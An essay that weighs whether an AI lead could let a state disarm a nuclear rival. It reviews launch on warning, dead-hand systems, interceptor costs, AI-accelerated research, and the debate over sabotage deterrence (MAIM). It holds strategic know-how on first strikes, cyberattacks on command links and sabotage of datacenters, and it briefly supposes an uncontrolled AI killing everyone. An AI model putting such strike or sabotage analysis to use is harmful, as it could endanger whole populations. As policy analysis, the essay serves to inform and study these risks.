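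Pimpale's study divides launch on warning into steps: sensors gather evidence of an attack, the information reaches the leaders, they assess it and send launch codes, crews fire the missiles, and the missiles fly clear of the silos. An attacker that delays any step long enough can hit many missiles on the ground. It could jam communications, exploit software flaws, or strike during a solar flare so that the defender doubts its sensors. It could also kill the leaders, since Pimpale thinks transferring authority to their backups would probably take more than 30 minutes.

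Much of a first strike wouldn't require advanced AI. Missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to decide what to do. AI would help most with hacking, which Pimpale calls the "hardest to guarantee" because a defender that detects a probe may raise its alert level. According to the June article, attackers are unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though newly discovered flaws could help them confuse or delay the response.

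A delay is much less useful to the attacker than a permanent shutdown. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that an attack on command links would buy only a few minutes or hours. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons one by one, so the survivor calculation would apply again, with somewhat better odds. The remote deactivation that Aschenbrenner imagines in *Situational Awareness* would avoid this problem, but he gives no mechanism for it.

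### Keeping the ability to retaliate

States can protect their command links by having many of them. Winter-Levy says nuclear powers use several networks, with different software and radio frequencies, and some equipment that may not be digital. If Large has a 90% chance of cutting each of ten independent links, its chance of cutting all ten is only about 35%. A flaw common to all ten would defeat this protection, which is a good reason to keep some of the old equipment that Goldstein and Salib find reassuring.

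Some of the backups are physically hard to reach. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the Earth's curvature limits how far radar can track an airborne command post, and that the major nuclear powers have hundreds or thousands of satellites. Backup links probably add less accident risk than the other protections, because they don't change who may order a launch. Accident risk is greater if a state protects its forces by communicating with them less, since a crew that hears little from headquarters has fewer chances to learn of a mistake.

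Delegating launch authority can let a country retaliate even if its leaders are killed. Goldstein and Salib note that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and they suggest that the United States might spread this authority more widely if it feared assassination by drone. Britain already delegates in a limited way. A submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. Cutting the link to that submarine would therefore not make it safe to attack Britain. But a commander could wrongly take lost contact as proof that Britain has been destroyed, and each additional person with launch authority could start a nuclear war by mistake or on purpose.

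Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles by firing them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale thinks the United States probably still waits for a confirmed detonation before launching its land-based missiles, as a White House official said it did in 1997. Russia announced in 2024 that reliable information about a massive incoming attack could justify nuclear use, and a Chinese military document also permits launch before impact. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would in practice wait for at least one detonation. An attacker can't count on that delay, but the possibility of it makes launch on warning a weaker protection than the official policies suggest.

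The danger is a false alarm. One night in 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when he got a second call saying it was a mistake. Accounts differ on whether the cause was a faulty computer chip or a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off a cloud for a missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly didn't believe the warning.

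The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Petrov could dismiss the alarm on his console because he understood how the satellites worked and how they could fail. An official given a 94% probability of a launch by an opaque AI model would find it much harder to judge whether the model was wrong. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI in command systems may cause both false alarms and missed attacks.

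### Automatic retaliation

A "dead hand" system is the most direct answer to an attack on the leadership, because killing the leaders activates it. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national command was gone, but Pimpale says it only transferred launch authority to a crew in a bunker, who would then decide whether to launch. Pimpale's version seems more likely because it draws on an interview with a retired Soviet general, who said that planners had considered full automation and rejected it as too likely to start an accidental war. Either version would have made killing the leadership a poor way to prevent retaliation.

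Goldstein and Salib imagine a more extreme system that launches unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals to stop it. An attacker who cut the command link to prevent a launch would then cause one. A solar storm or a lost code might also cause a launch. They also suggest that a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against that threat, but carrying it out could also ruin the state that made it.

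AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, partly because they would lack training data and be vulnerable to deception. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses an agreement between the United States and China that AI should never make this decision. But Goldstein and Salib's system needs only a timer and a code, so a shortage of training data wouldn't stop a frightened government from building it.

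A state could also use an automatic system to coerce others. In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe a survey about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. The survey covered more than 100 serving British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public, according to Fakti's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their work. When the threat was automated, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and the members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support backing down.

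The effect was moderate, and many participants didn't change their minds. Still, it suggests that governments have an incentive to claim they have a dead hand even if they don't, and an attacker might have trouble telling which claims are true.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

Even if Large could destroy each weapon with a probability of 0.99974, enough for a 90% chance of destroying all 400, its leader would need a reason to believe that figure. To be 95% confident of missing no more than one weapon in 3,800, Large would need about 11,400 independent tests without a failure. It could fire missiles at dummy silos or follow submarines for months without attacking them, but it could not practise the whole operation against an opponent who was trying to survive.

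Hacking is especially hard to test. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker can't try its malware on the real command network, because the trial might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to build a virtual or physical model of the target, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world. It would probably also need persistent access to the real network, and the longer it stayed, the more chances the defender would have to notice it.

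Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had detected every decoy and deception, and then order an attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

A higher estimate from the AI might not help much. Suppose the AI gives the strike a 99% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI has misunderstood something important about the enemy, and that the strike would then have only a 10% chance of succeeding. In this hypothetical case, the overall chance of success is about 81%. If the AI improves the plan and raises its estimate to 99.9%, the overall chance rises only to about 82%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the AI has misunderstood the enemy.

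Large can't rehearse a first strike, which is a strong objection to the claim that a careful leader would strike but a weaker reason to predict that nobody will. The Irregular Warfare Center worries that opaque systems push officials toward action by presenting conclusions with unjustified confidence. It is writing about a crisis in which a state thinks it is under attack, but a leader planning a first strike could also trust such conclusions too much. The lack of a rehearsal protects Small only if Large's leader understands how uncertain an unrehearsed strike is.

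### Whether simulation or secret access could replace a rehearsal

The best reply is that a superintelligence might not need a rehearsal. It could reconstruct Small's command network from stolen designs and intercepted traffic, then test an attack on the copy millions of times. If it already had secret access to the real network, it could correct the copy wherever the two differed. It could also watch Small's own exercises to see how crews responded when a message arrived late or a link failed.

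This reply addresses the 20% doubt in the example, since secret access would give the president evidence about the real target. It works best for the digital parts of the system. Network access would not reveal what a prime minister had written in a letter locked in a submarine's safe, or whether the commander would obey it. Small could also change its software or procedures the day before the attack, and Large would have to notice in time.

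None of the strategists seems to have made this argument in print. Aschenbrenner writes that superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's military, but in that passage he doesn't explain how the attacker would know beforehand that it would work. Pimpale considers keeping preparations secret, for example by disguising orbiting nuclear weapons as a space datacentre, but secrecy would help the attacker surprise the defender, not predict whether the strike would succeed. Winter-Levy, a critic rather than one of the strategists, raised the possibility of simulation to explain its limits.

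The strategists have addressed redundancy much more fully than confidence. The table covers only the passages where they make the nuclear argument.

| Author | Redundant weapons | Backup and automatic retaliation | Confidence without a rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Anticipated in part: several methods at once, with interceptors for survivors | Not anticipated | Not anticipated |
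| Amodei, January 2026 | No reply in the essay | Answered in part: influence operations against the people who run nuclear systems | No reply in the essay |
| Pimpale, June 2026 | Answered: missile defence handles what the strike misses | Answered in part: fast missiles, confusion and delay | No reply in the article |

Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipated the redundancy objection. Their footnote describes undersea drones that would all attack at once, but it covers only submarines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later replied to their critics, so how they are classified depends on that reply.

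*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes superintelligence as seriously as any of the strategists do, yet accepts that a first strike alone would be too uncertain to justify. The essay agrees with the critics on this point but isn't making a concession, since it withdraws no earlier claim. It still argues that a strike combined with missile defences could succeed. Pimpale's answer on redundancy relies on the same combination, and on the defender being unable to add weapons faster than the attacker can add interceptors.

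## Whether rivals would have time to repair their deterrents

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. The country it threatened could use that time to add warheads and decoys, jam sensors, or move its launchers somewhere safer. Winter-Levy relies on this possibility when he predicts that nuclear powers will keep adapting to each other's technology. Pimpale replies that the state with better AI could defeat each repair faster than its rival could make the next one.

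### Two precedents from the Cold War

In the late 1950s, American engineers designed a missile defence called Nike Zeus to stop a few dozen Soviet missiles. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. The engineers responded with Nike-X, which added faster radars and a short-range interceptor that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. But a large city might have needed several batteries of these interceptors, so defending the whole country would have been extremely expensive. In 1967 the Johnson administration cut the plan back to a limited defence, mainly against China, and a later version protected only missile silos. That version's only site became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to stop funding it the same year.

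Early Soviet submarines had to sail close to America because their missiles had a short range, and the US Navy laid microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to hear them pass. In the 1980s the Soviets fitted longer-range missiles and kept the submarines near home. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables, and probably kept their advantage in tracking them.

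Pimpale recounts both episodes in his full study. Winter-Levy expects most future contests to resemble the first, in which the threatened side simply built more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could make them more like the second.

### Pimpale's scenario

Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, and used to work on AI evaluations. He did not help write the earlier strategy texts, but he makes a much more detailed case for a disarming strike than any of them.

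Pimpale's case doesn't require superintelligence. He sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. In the scenario, AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work, and it helps human engineers design hardware. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in the series, he argues that today's language models point to a slow takeoff at best, in which AI takes months or years to go from human level to strongly superintelligent. He thinks a decisive advantage is less likely in a slow takeoff because several projects may be advancing at once.

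He also argues that only the United States or China could attempt the strike, because only they have both leading AI companies and very large defence budgets. He considers Russia only as a target. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible version, but mostly leaves aside whether a government would order one.

Pimpale sets out six requirements for an attacker, from suppressing launch on warning to overcoming the nuclear taboo. He says no attacker has been able to meet them because doing so on the necessary scale costs too much, but he doesn't think physics rules any of them out. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make several very large programmes affordable.

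- Radar satellites would watch roads and oceans continuously. Laser satellites and underwater drones would help find and follow submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.
- Hundreds of cheap ground-based interceptors would each carry tens of "kill vehicles", small craft that ram incoming warheads. Another 100,000 interceptors in orbit would hit missiles while their engines were still burning.
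- More accurate missiles would destroy silos with much smaller warheads. A missile that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo needs a 5-kiloton warhead, but one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons. Pimpale thinks this could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

The first programme is meant to answer the objection that submarines and trucks can hide, and the second is meant to answer the objection that some weapons will always survive. The third addresses the nuclear taboo, though a smaller warhead may not reassure leaders who oppose any use of nuclear weapons. None of the three programmes lets a president rehearse the attack.

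### What it costs to stop one missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon, divided by what the other side spends to add it. Pimpale illustrates it with a missile that costs $1 million. If an interceptor costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 and the side adding missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the advantage shifts to the defender.

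This illustration assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Suppose instead that Small adds a missile with eight warheads at an invented price of $50 million. Pimpale gives each current American interceptor a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If Large fires six at one warhead and they fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.45⁶, or about 99.2%. Firing six at each of the eight warheads would take 48 interceptors, more than the 44 the United States has, and would still leave a 6% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

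The table uses Pimpale's prices for interceptors and silos, and treats extra kill vehicles as free.

| What Large builds | Cost of stopping Small's missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Today's interceptors at $70 million each | $3.4 billion | 67 |
| The same design at $3 million each | $144 million | 2.9 |
| Ten kill vehicles on each $3 million interceptor | $15 million | 0.3 |
| The same, with a $21 million silo for each interceptor | $120 million | 2.4 |
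| Ten kill vehicles each, no silos, but Small adds nine convincing decoys per warhead | $144 million | 2.9 |

To gain the advantage, Large needs cheaper interceptors, many kill vehicles on each one, a cheap way to store them, and a way to recognise decoys. Pimpale proposes answers to the last three needs, including putting several interceptors in one silo and using laser pulses to identify decoys. A pulse could nudge a lightweight decoy off course while hardly moving a real warhead. If either of these methods fails, Small can afford to keep adding missiles.

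The interceptors in orbit have a worse cost ratio. They circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are near any launch site at a given moment, and each can be used once. Pimpale supposes that Large needs 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. He puts the cost of 100,000 at about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. Each extra missile therefore costs Large about $2 billion, 40 times what Small pays in this example. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure of more than 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, and many times that for a modern missile with a faster boost. At Pimpale's prices, 1,600 interceptors would cost $320 million, still more than six times the price of Small's missile.

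Pimpale can reply that the interceptors only have to stop missiles that survive the first strike. If the strike destroys 95% of them, Small must build 20 missiles, for $1 billion, to have one more survive on average. The cost ratio for interceptors in orbit then falls from 40 to 2, not counting what Large spends to destroy the other 19. This is a good reply for missiles in silos, but much weaker for a submarine that Large hasn't found, because all its missiles survive together. By Pimpale's figures, a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles, so one with 20 could fire twice as many as his $20 billion constellation is meant to stop. The ground-based interceptors would have to stop the rest.

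A rich country can also tolerate a bad ratio for some time. The United States spends more than $800 billion on defence each year, and twenty billion dollars is about 2.5% of that. The ratio matters more if Small keeps building.

### Whether the prices are believable

The $20 billion estimate depends on two large price cuts. Pimpale assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100, compared with about $1,600 today, and that an interceptor will cost $100,000 to build. A 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American system that was never built, equals $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At those building costs and today's launch prices, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost roughly $250 billion to $300 billion. The United States could still pay that over several years, but defending against each extra missile in a salvo would then cost it $25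 billion or more.

Pimpale bases his expected savings partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration, sales and similar work. He thinks AI could automate most of this work. If AI did all of it for free, costs would fall to 31% to 51% of the original total, making the rockets two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching them by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

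That remaining cost does include some engineering work, and suppliers' prices could fall too. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars, because the manufacturer spreads its development and testing costs over very few sales. This is a good argument for components that few customers buy. But someone still has to weld the fuel tanks and test the engines, and Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

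The saving on the ground-based interceptor is more believable, because not all of it has to come from AI. Pimpale thinks an efficient company such as SpaceX could already build a $70 million interceptor for about a quarter of the price. AI would then have to cut the cost about sixfold to reach $3 million. Together, the accounts support a substantial saving from AI but don't establish a tenfold one.

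### Repairs that take months

Hiding trucks from radar satellites is fairly cheap. Small could cover a few hundred miles of remote road with metal mesh to block radar and a layer of opaque fabric to block cameras. Pimpale thinks this would take weeks or months. Large might then build satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh. Small could respond by sealing and ventilating the covered road, or by powering the trucks with an electric rail.

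Pimpale argues that each round costs Small more. By the end, Small has replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive network of fixed tunnels, much like the schemes that the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. But he accepts that many trucks would plausibly survive in such a network. If they did, Small would be better off with the tunnels than with a cheaper force that no longer worked as a deterrent.

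Submarines take much longer to replace. Pimpale expects a new class to take five to seven years at best, even with AI doing most of the design work, while Large could build its ocean surveillance in two to four. Small can't redesign its fleet in that time, but its submarines can still patrol deeper and more slowly, deploy decoys, or pass friendly sensors to expose any drone following them.

If Small becomes worried, its fastest repair is to send out more of its trucks and submarines, which requires no new technology and removes most of the advantage of a peacetime surprise attack. This is a serious problem for Pimpale's scenario, because his missile defences would take three to five years to build and he thinks hiding them would be impractical. He says they suit a public build-up better than a secret one. China protested strongly when the United States put an anti-missile system in South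 Korea to protect it from the North, so Beijing is unlikely to ignore 100,000 interceptors overhead. Unless Large could hide the defences, it would have to attack a country that had already dispersed its forces.

Some preparations are easier to hide. For example, Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt future Starlink communications satellites to work as radars. Small might then lose its hiding places without knowing it. But Pimpale doubts that anyone could keep such a secret for long, and the satellites would not stop the missiles that survived.

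Pimpale also considers whether a desperate state could give up on missiles and turn to "salted" bombs, which contain a material such as cobalt to produce long-lasting fallout. As with Goldstein and Salib's hidden stockpile, Small would detonate them at home, and the wind would carry the fallout to Large. He thinks they could deter even a country with a large AI lead, if enough of them went off. But they would kill many of Small's own people, and their fixed locations would make them vulnerable to a first strike. The bombs also make his case less decisive, because even with a working missile defence, Large could face retaliation it considered unacceptable.

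Small could instead ask for a treaty, but Pimpale expects the terms to be bad. Large would bargain based on the strength it expects to have later, and Small would worry that Large might break the agreement once it was even stronger. To reassure Small, Large could place recent missile designs or AI models in escrow, which Small would receive if Large cheated. That might work, but Large has little reason to sign if it is confident of winning.

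Pimpale acknowledges that three problems might prevent the strike altogether. Factories depend on unwritten skills that AI may not learn easily, the operation would need extraordinary coordination without a single leak, and defenders would respond. He concludes that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable. His reply to the adaptation objection still counts as "answered" because he names the likely repairs and gives reasons to think a country with better AI could overcome many of them.

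### Arsenals that buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives more weight than Pimpale does to countries' ability to adapt, but only for some countries. It argues that nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before they could diversify their arsenal. AI-driven research could produce a jump of that size.

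On this view, an arsenal makes an attacker hesitate, which gives the country that owns it time to strengthen its deterrent. Whether that time helps depends on whether the country has its own advanced AI.

The essay's answer to whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent is "Probably not", because China would have time to repair it. Washington would be too uncertain of success to strike, and China would use its own AI to automate industry, develop new weapons and protect its leaders from manipulation. Those steps would make a strike's success even less certain and give China more time. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, an estimate the essay calls generous. In that period, a rival could add many warheads, smuggle bombs into the United States, or sabotage the unfinished system.

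Russia has a much bigger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia will weaken until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers are in even more danger because they have fewer warheads to intercept and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

The argument about Russia is weaker than the one about China. A government can survive while its economy falls ever further behind, as North Korea's has for decades. If Russia did collapse, it would still have thousands of warheads, so the leading country would have outlasted the Russian government without disarming Russia. But the essay does expose a gap in the objection that rivals would adapt. Critics usually cite how Russia and the United States countered each other's weapons during the Cold War, when both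 could design good weapons. They have less evidence about a contest in which one side's research runs ten times faster.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The leader's research can probably run that much faster only if AI speeds up its own improvement. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to improve its AI faster and so extend its lead.

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether that loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

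The first factor is the return to research. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly triples, so the paper sets this at 1. The second is how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient, estimated at about 6.5. The third is how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. For the product of the three to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The paper's rough estimate is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. It concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

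A product of 0.6 is compatible with very fast progress, because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss rival countries, but in their model a product below 1 means that growth slows as algorithms improve, if other inputs stay fixed. Two countries with the same researchers and chips would therefore tend to converge. If the product were above 1, the leading country would pull away. Pimpale's flywheel therefore requires a product above 1, unless the leader also has more chips or better researchers.

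The 9% figure is weak because it comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Two of them discussed an earlier version in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which measures AI capabilities. They called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

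AI does much more of the coding than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that write and edit entire files on their own. Finding new improvements seems harder for it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a project whose contributors had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training further, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the models started from a March 2026 record that was already highly optimised, and newer models may do better.

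### From faster research to working weapons

Even if the feedback loop becomes strong enough, we can't infer from faster AI research how quickly a country can deploy weapons. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result, without improving as much at other valuable work. For example, an AI that halves the cost of training its successor may be no better than its predecessor at finding out why a rocket engine cracks.

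Physical work also limits how much AI can shorten a weapons programme. Suppose a missile defence would normally take ten years, four for design and software and six for testing, manufacturing and deployment. If AI made the design and software work ten times faster, the programme would still take 6.4 years, and even if that work were instantaneous, the programme would take six. Pimpale accepts this principle, known as Amdahl's law, and expects weapons research to reach a point where the AIs are waiting for people to run experiments.

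Deploying his orbiting interceptors could still take a lot of physical work. At one tonne each, 100,000 of them would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so a rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times, or almost every day for three years. Aschenbrenner's robot factories could build the rockets faster, but only after the factories themselves were built.

Slow construction helps a rival that is close behind in AI. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Suppose that in January 2034 Large reaches the level of AI it needs, and then takes three years to build its defences. Small reaches the same level in August 2034 and then has 29 months to use it on countermeasures before the defences are ready. Large's AI will have improved by then, but Small may need only tunnels, decoys and more submarines at sea. A country in Russia's position would have the same three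 years, but no comparable AI to help it.

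## The Superintelligence Strategy authors' reply to their critics

A government that doubts it can repair its deterrent in time could instead stop the rival's AI before it produces any weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases MAIM on that option, proposing that governments turn threats of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence.

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere objected that threats of sabotage would not work or might start a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published on 22 September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a journal Hendrycks edits. Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, had worked closely on the original paper. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers most of the objections to sabotage, some of them well. It hardly discusses whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal, though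 much of the case for sabotage depends on this.

### How sabotage would hold back a race

Suppose Large starts an intelligence recursion and Small finds out by reading its engineers' messages. Small's hackers could secretly sabotage the training so that the finished AI performs poorly. If Large continued, Small could openly attack the datacenter's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it, then fire missiles at the datacenter, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. This sequence is called an escalation ladder. If Large knows that Small will escalate as far as necessary, Large has little reason to start the recursion.

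Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is believable because datacenters are easy to hit. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still wreck it. They want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend building datacenters far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They intend the standoff to end with a slow recursion under international supervision and a negotiated sharing of the benefits.

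Small has two possible reasons to sabotage Large's project. Large might lose control of its AI, which could then kill everyone, or Large might keep control and use the AI to dominate Small. Small's 100 warheads can't protect it from an AI that nobody controls. But they can deter Large, so domination by Large would threaten Small's survival only if superintelligence could disarm the warheads or find a way around them.

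### Red lines that nobody can see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja credit to David Abecassis, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its red lines are the main weakness. Hendrycks had given thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A company can also approach the line gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the researchers' work, so no single step looks like a reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this problem "salami slicing" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

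Small would also have to notice what Large was doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips and datacenters could miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less than its American rivals, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips, wrongly conclude that superintelligence was close, and sabotage a national cloud-computing project. Arnold fears that each side would then be tempted to attack first because it expected the other to do so.

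MIRI also argues that the plan's reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish an intelligence recursion it can't detect, and it may not be able to detect one without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line because most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, just as courts manage with vague words such as "reasonable". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

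This is a good answer to anyone who thinks red lines must be precise, but it doesn't solve the problem of visibility. Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example of deterrence. Washington is vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but everyone would see the invasion. A national power cut would be just as obvious. But a recursion could begin inside a datacenter without any change visible from outside.

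Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to the circularity problem is that Small can begin with espionage, which doesn't need Large's permission. They say security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. That supports their answer for now, but a company that fears sabotage has a reason to improve its security.

### Sabotage that only delays

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

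Small-scale sabotage might well fail. MIRI points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, but that worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and he has not yet seen the sabotage stop AI development. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay he wrote after the reply, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

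An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose that Large would lose another 20 by continuing the race, and that winning would be worth 1,000. A 2% chance of winning would make racing worthwhile, so Small's sabotage must have at least a 98% chance of success to deter Large. If Small also threatens to impose a further loss of 180 on Large for racing, whether or not it wins, an 80% chance is enough. Small therefore has more reason to threaten targets unrelated to AI when its sabotage is weak, and those threats are more likely to start a war.

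Winning would also be worth less to Large if Small's nuclear weapons still worked. If that lowered the value to 100, sabotage with an 80% chance of success would be enough to deter Large without any further threat. A secure arsenal would therefore make MAIM easier to enforce, although Small would need MAIM less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat could steer Large toward less risky methods, and Large would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If Large fortified its datacenters and refused to negotiate, Small would at least have learned Large's intentions.

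That is a lower standard than the original paper's, which said that a state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". But Hendrycks and Khoja adopt the lower standard only for the sake of argument. They then argue that a state wouldn't attempt to dominate at all costs if it expected a robust response, so they answer this objection rather than concede it. Their answer is incomplete, because making Large's project slower and more expensive doesn't protect Small if the project eventually succeeds.

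### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. For example, a government can usually see nuclear missiles coming, tell who fired them, and be confident it can hit back. It might not see a rival's AI advance, and it can't be sure that sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the parallel with mutual assured destruction (MAD) was "pedagogical". They argue that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, in which a state disrupts a rival's threatening project without waiting to be attacked. That state wouldn't need to survive a first strike, and it wouldn't matter whether the rival could identify it as the saboteur. They are right that identification wouldn't matter, since a wrecked datacenter is out of action whoever wrecked it. But Hendrycks and his colleagues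 had invited the comparison by naming MAIM after MAD, and they wrote in their conclusion that states bidding for a monopoly should expect "a retaliatory response".

The reply therefore answers the objection but makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring. Unlike MAD, MAIM depends on a first strike against an AI project succeeding, or at least looking likely to succeed. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence.

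Hendrycks and Khoja draw a different comparison, to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. China had none either when the United States considered attacking its nuclear programme, and the United States still decided not to attack. Neither case is much help in judging sabotage between two countries that already have nuclear arsenals.

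### Whether MAIM causes the danger

The RAND authors warn that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In their clearest concession, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility, sudden advances and premature attacks make conflict more likely. But they say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce them.

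Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had written a paper about it. But an official doctrine could make sabotage more common, because governments would prepare for it and come to see it as normal. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect norms to become more accepting of it. When Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. That may be a good moral argument, but Large could still retaliate.

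Wildeford and Delaney also question whether governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies don't need much excuse to spy on a rival's AI, nor do military hackers to prepare attacks on its datacenters. This is a persuasive argument that states would prepare, but a political leader would still have to order the attack. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden and decisive loss of position.

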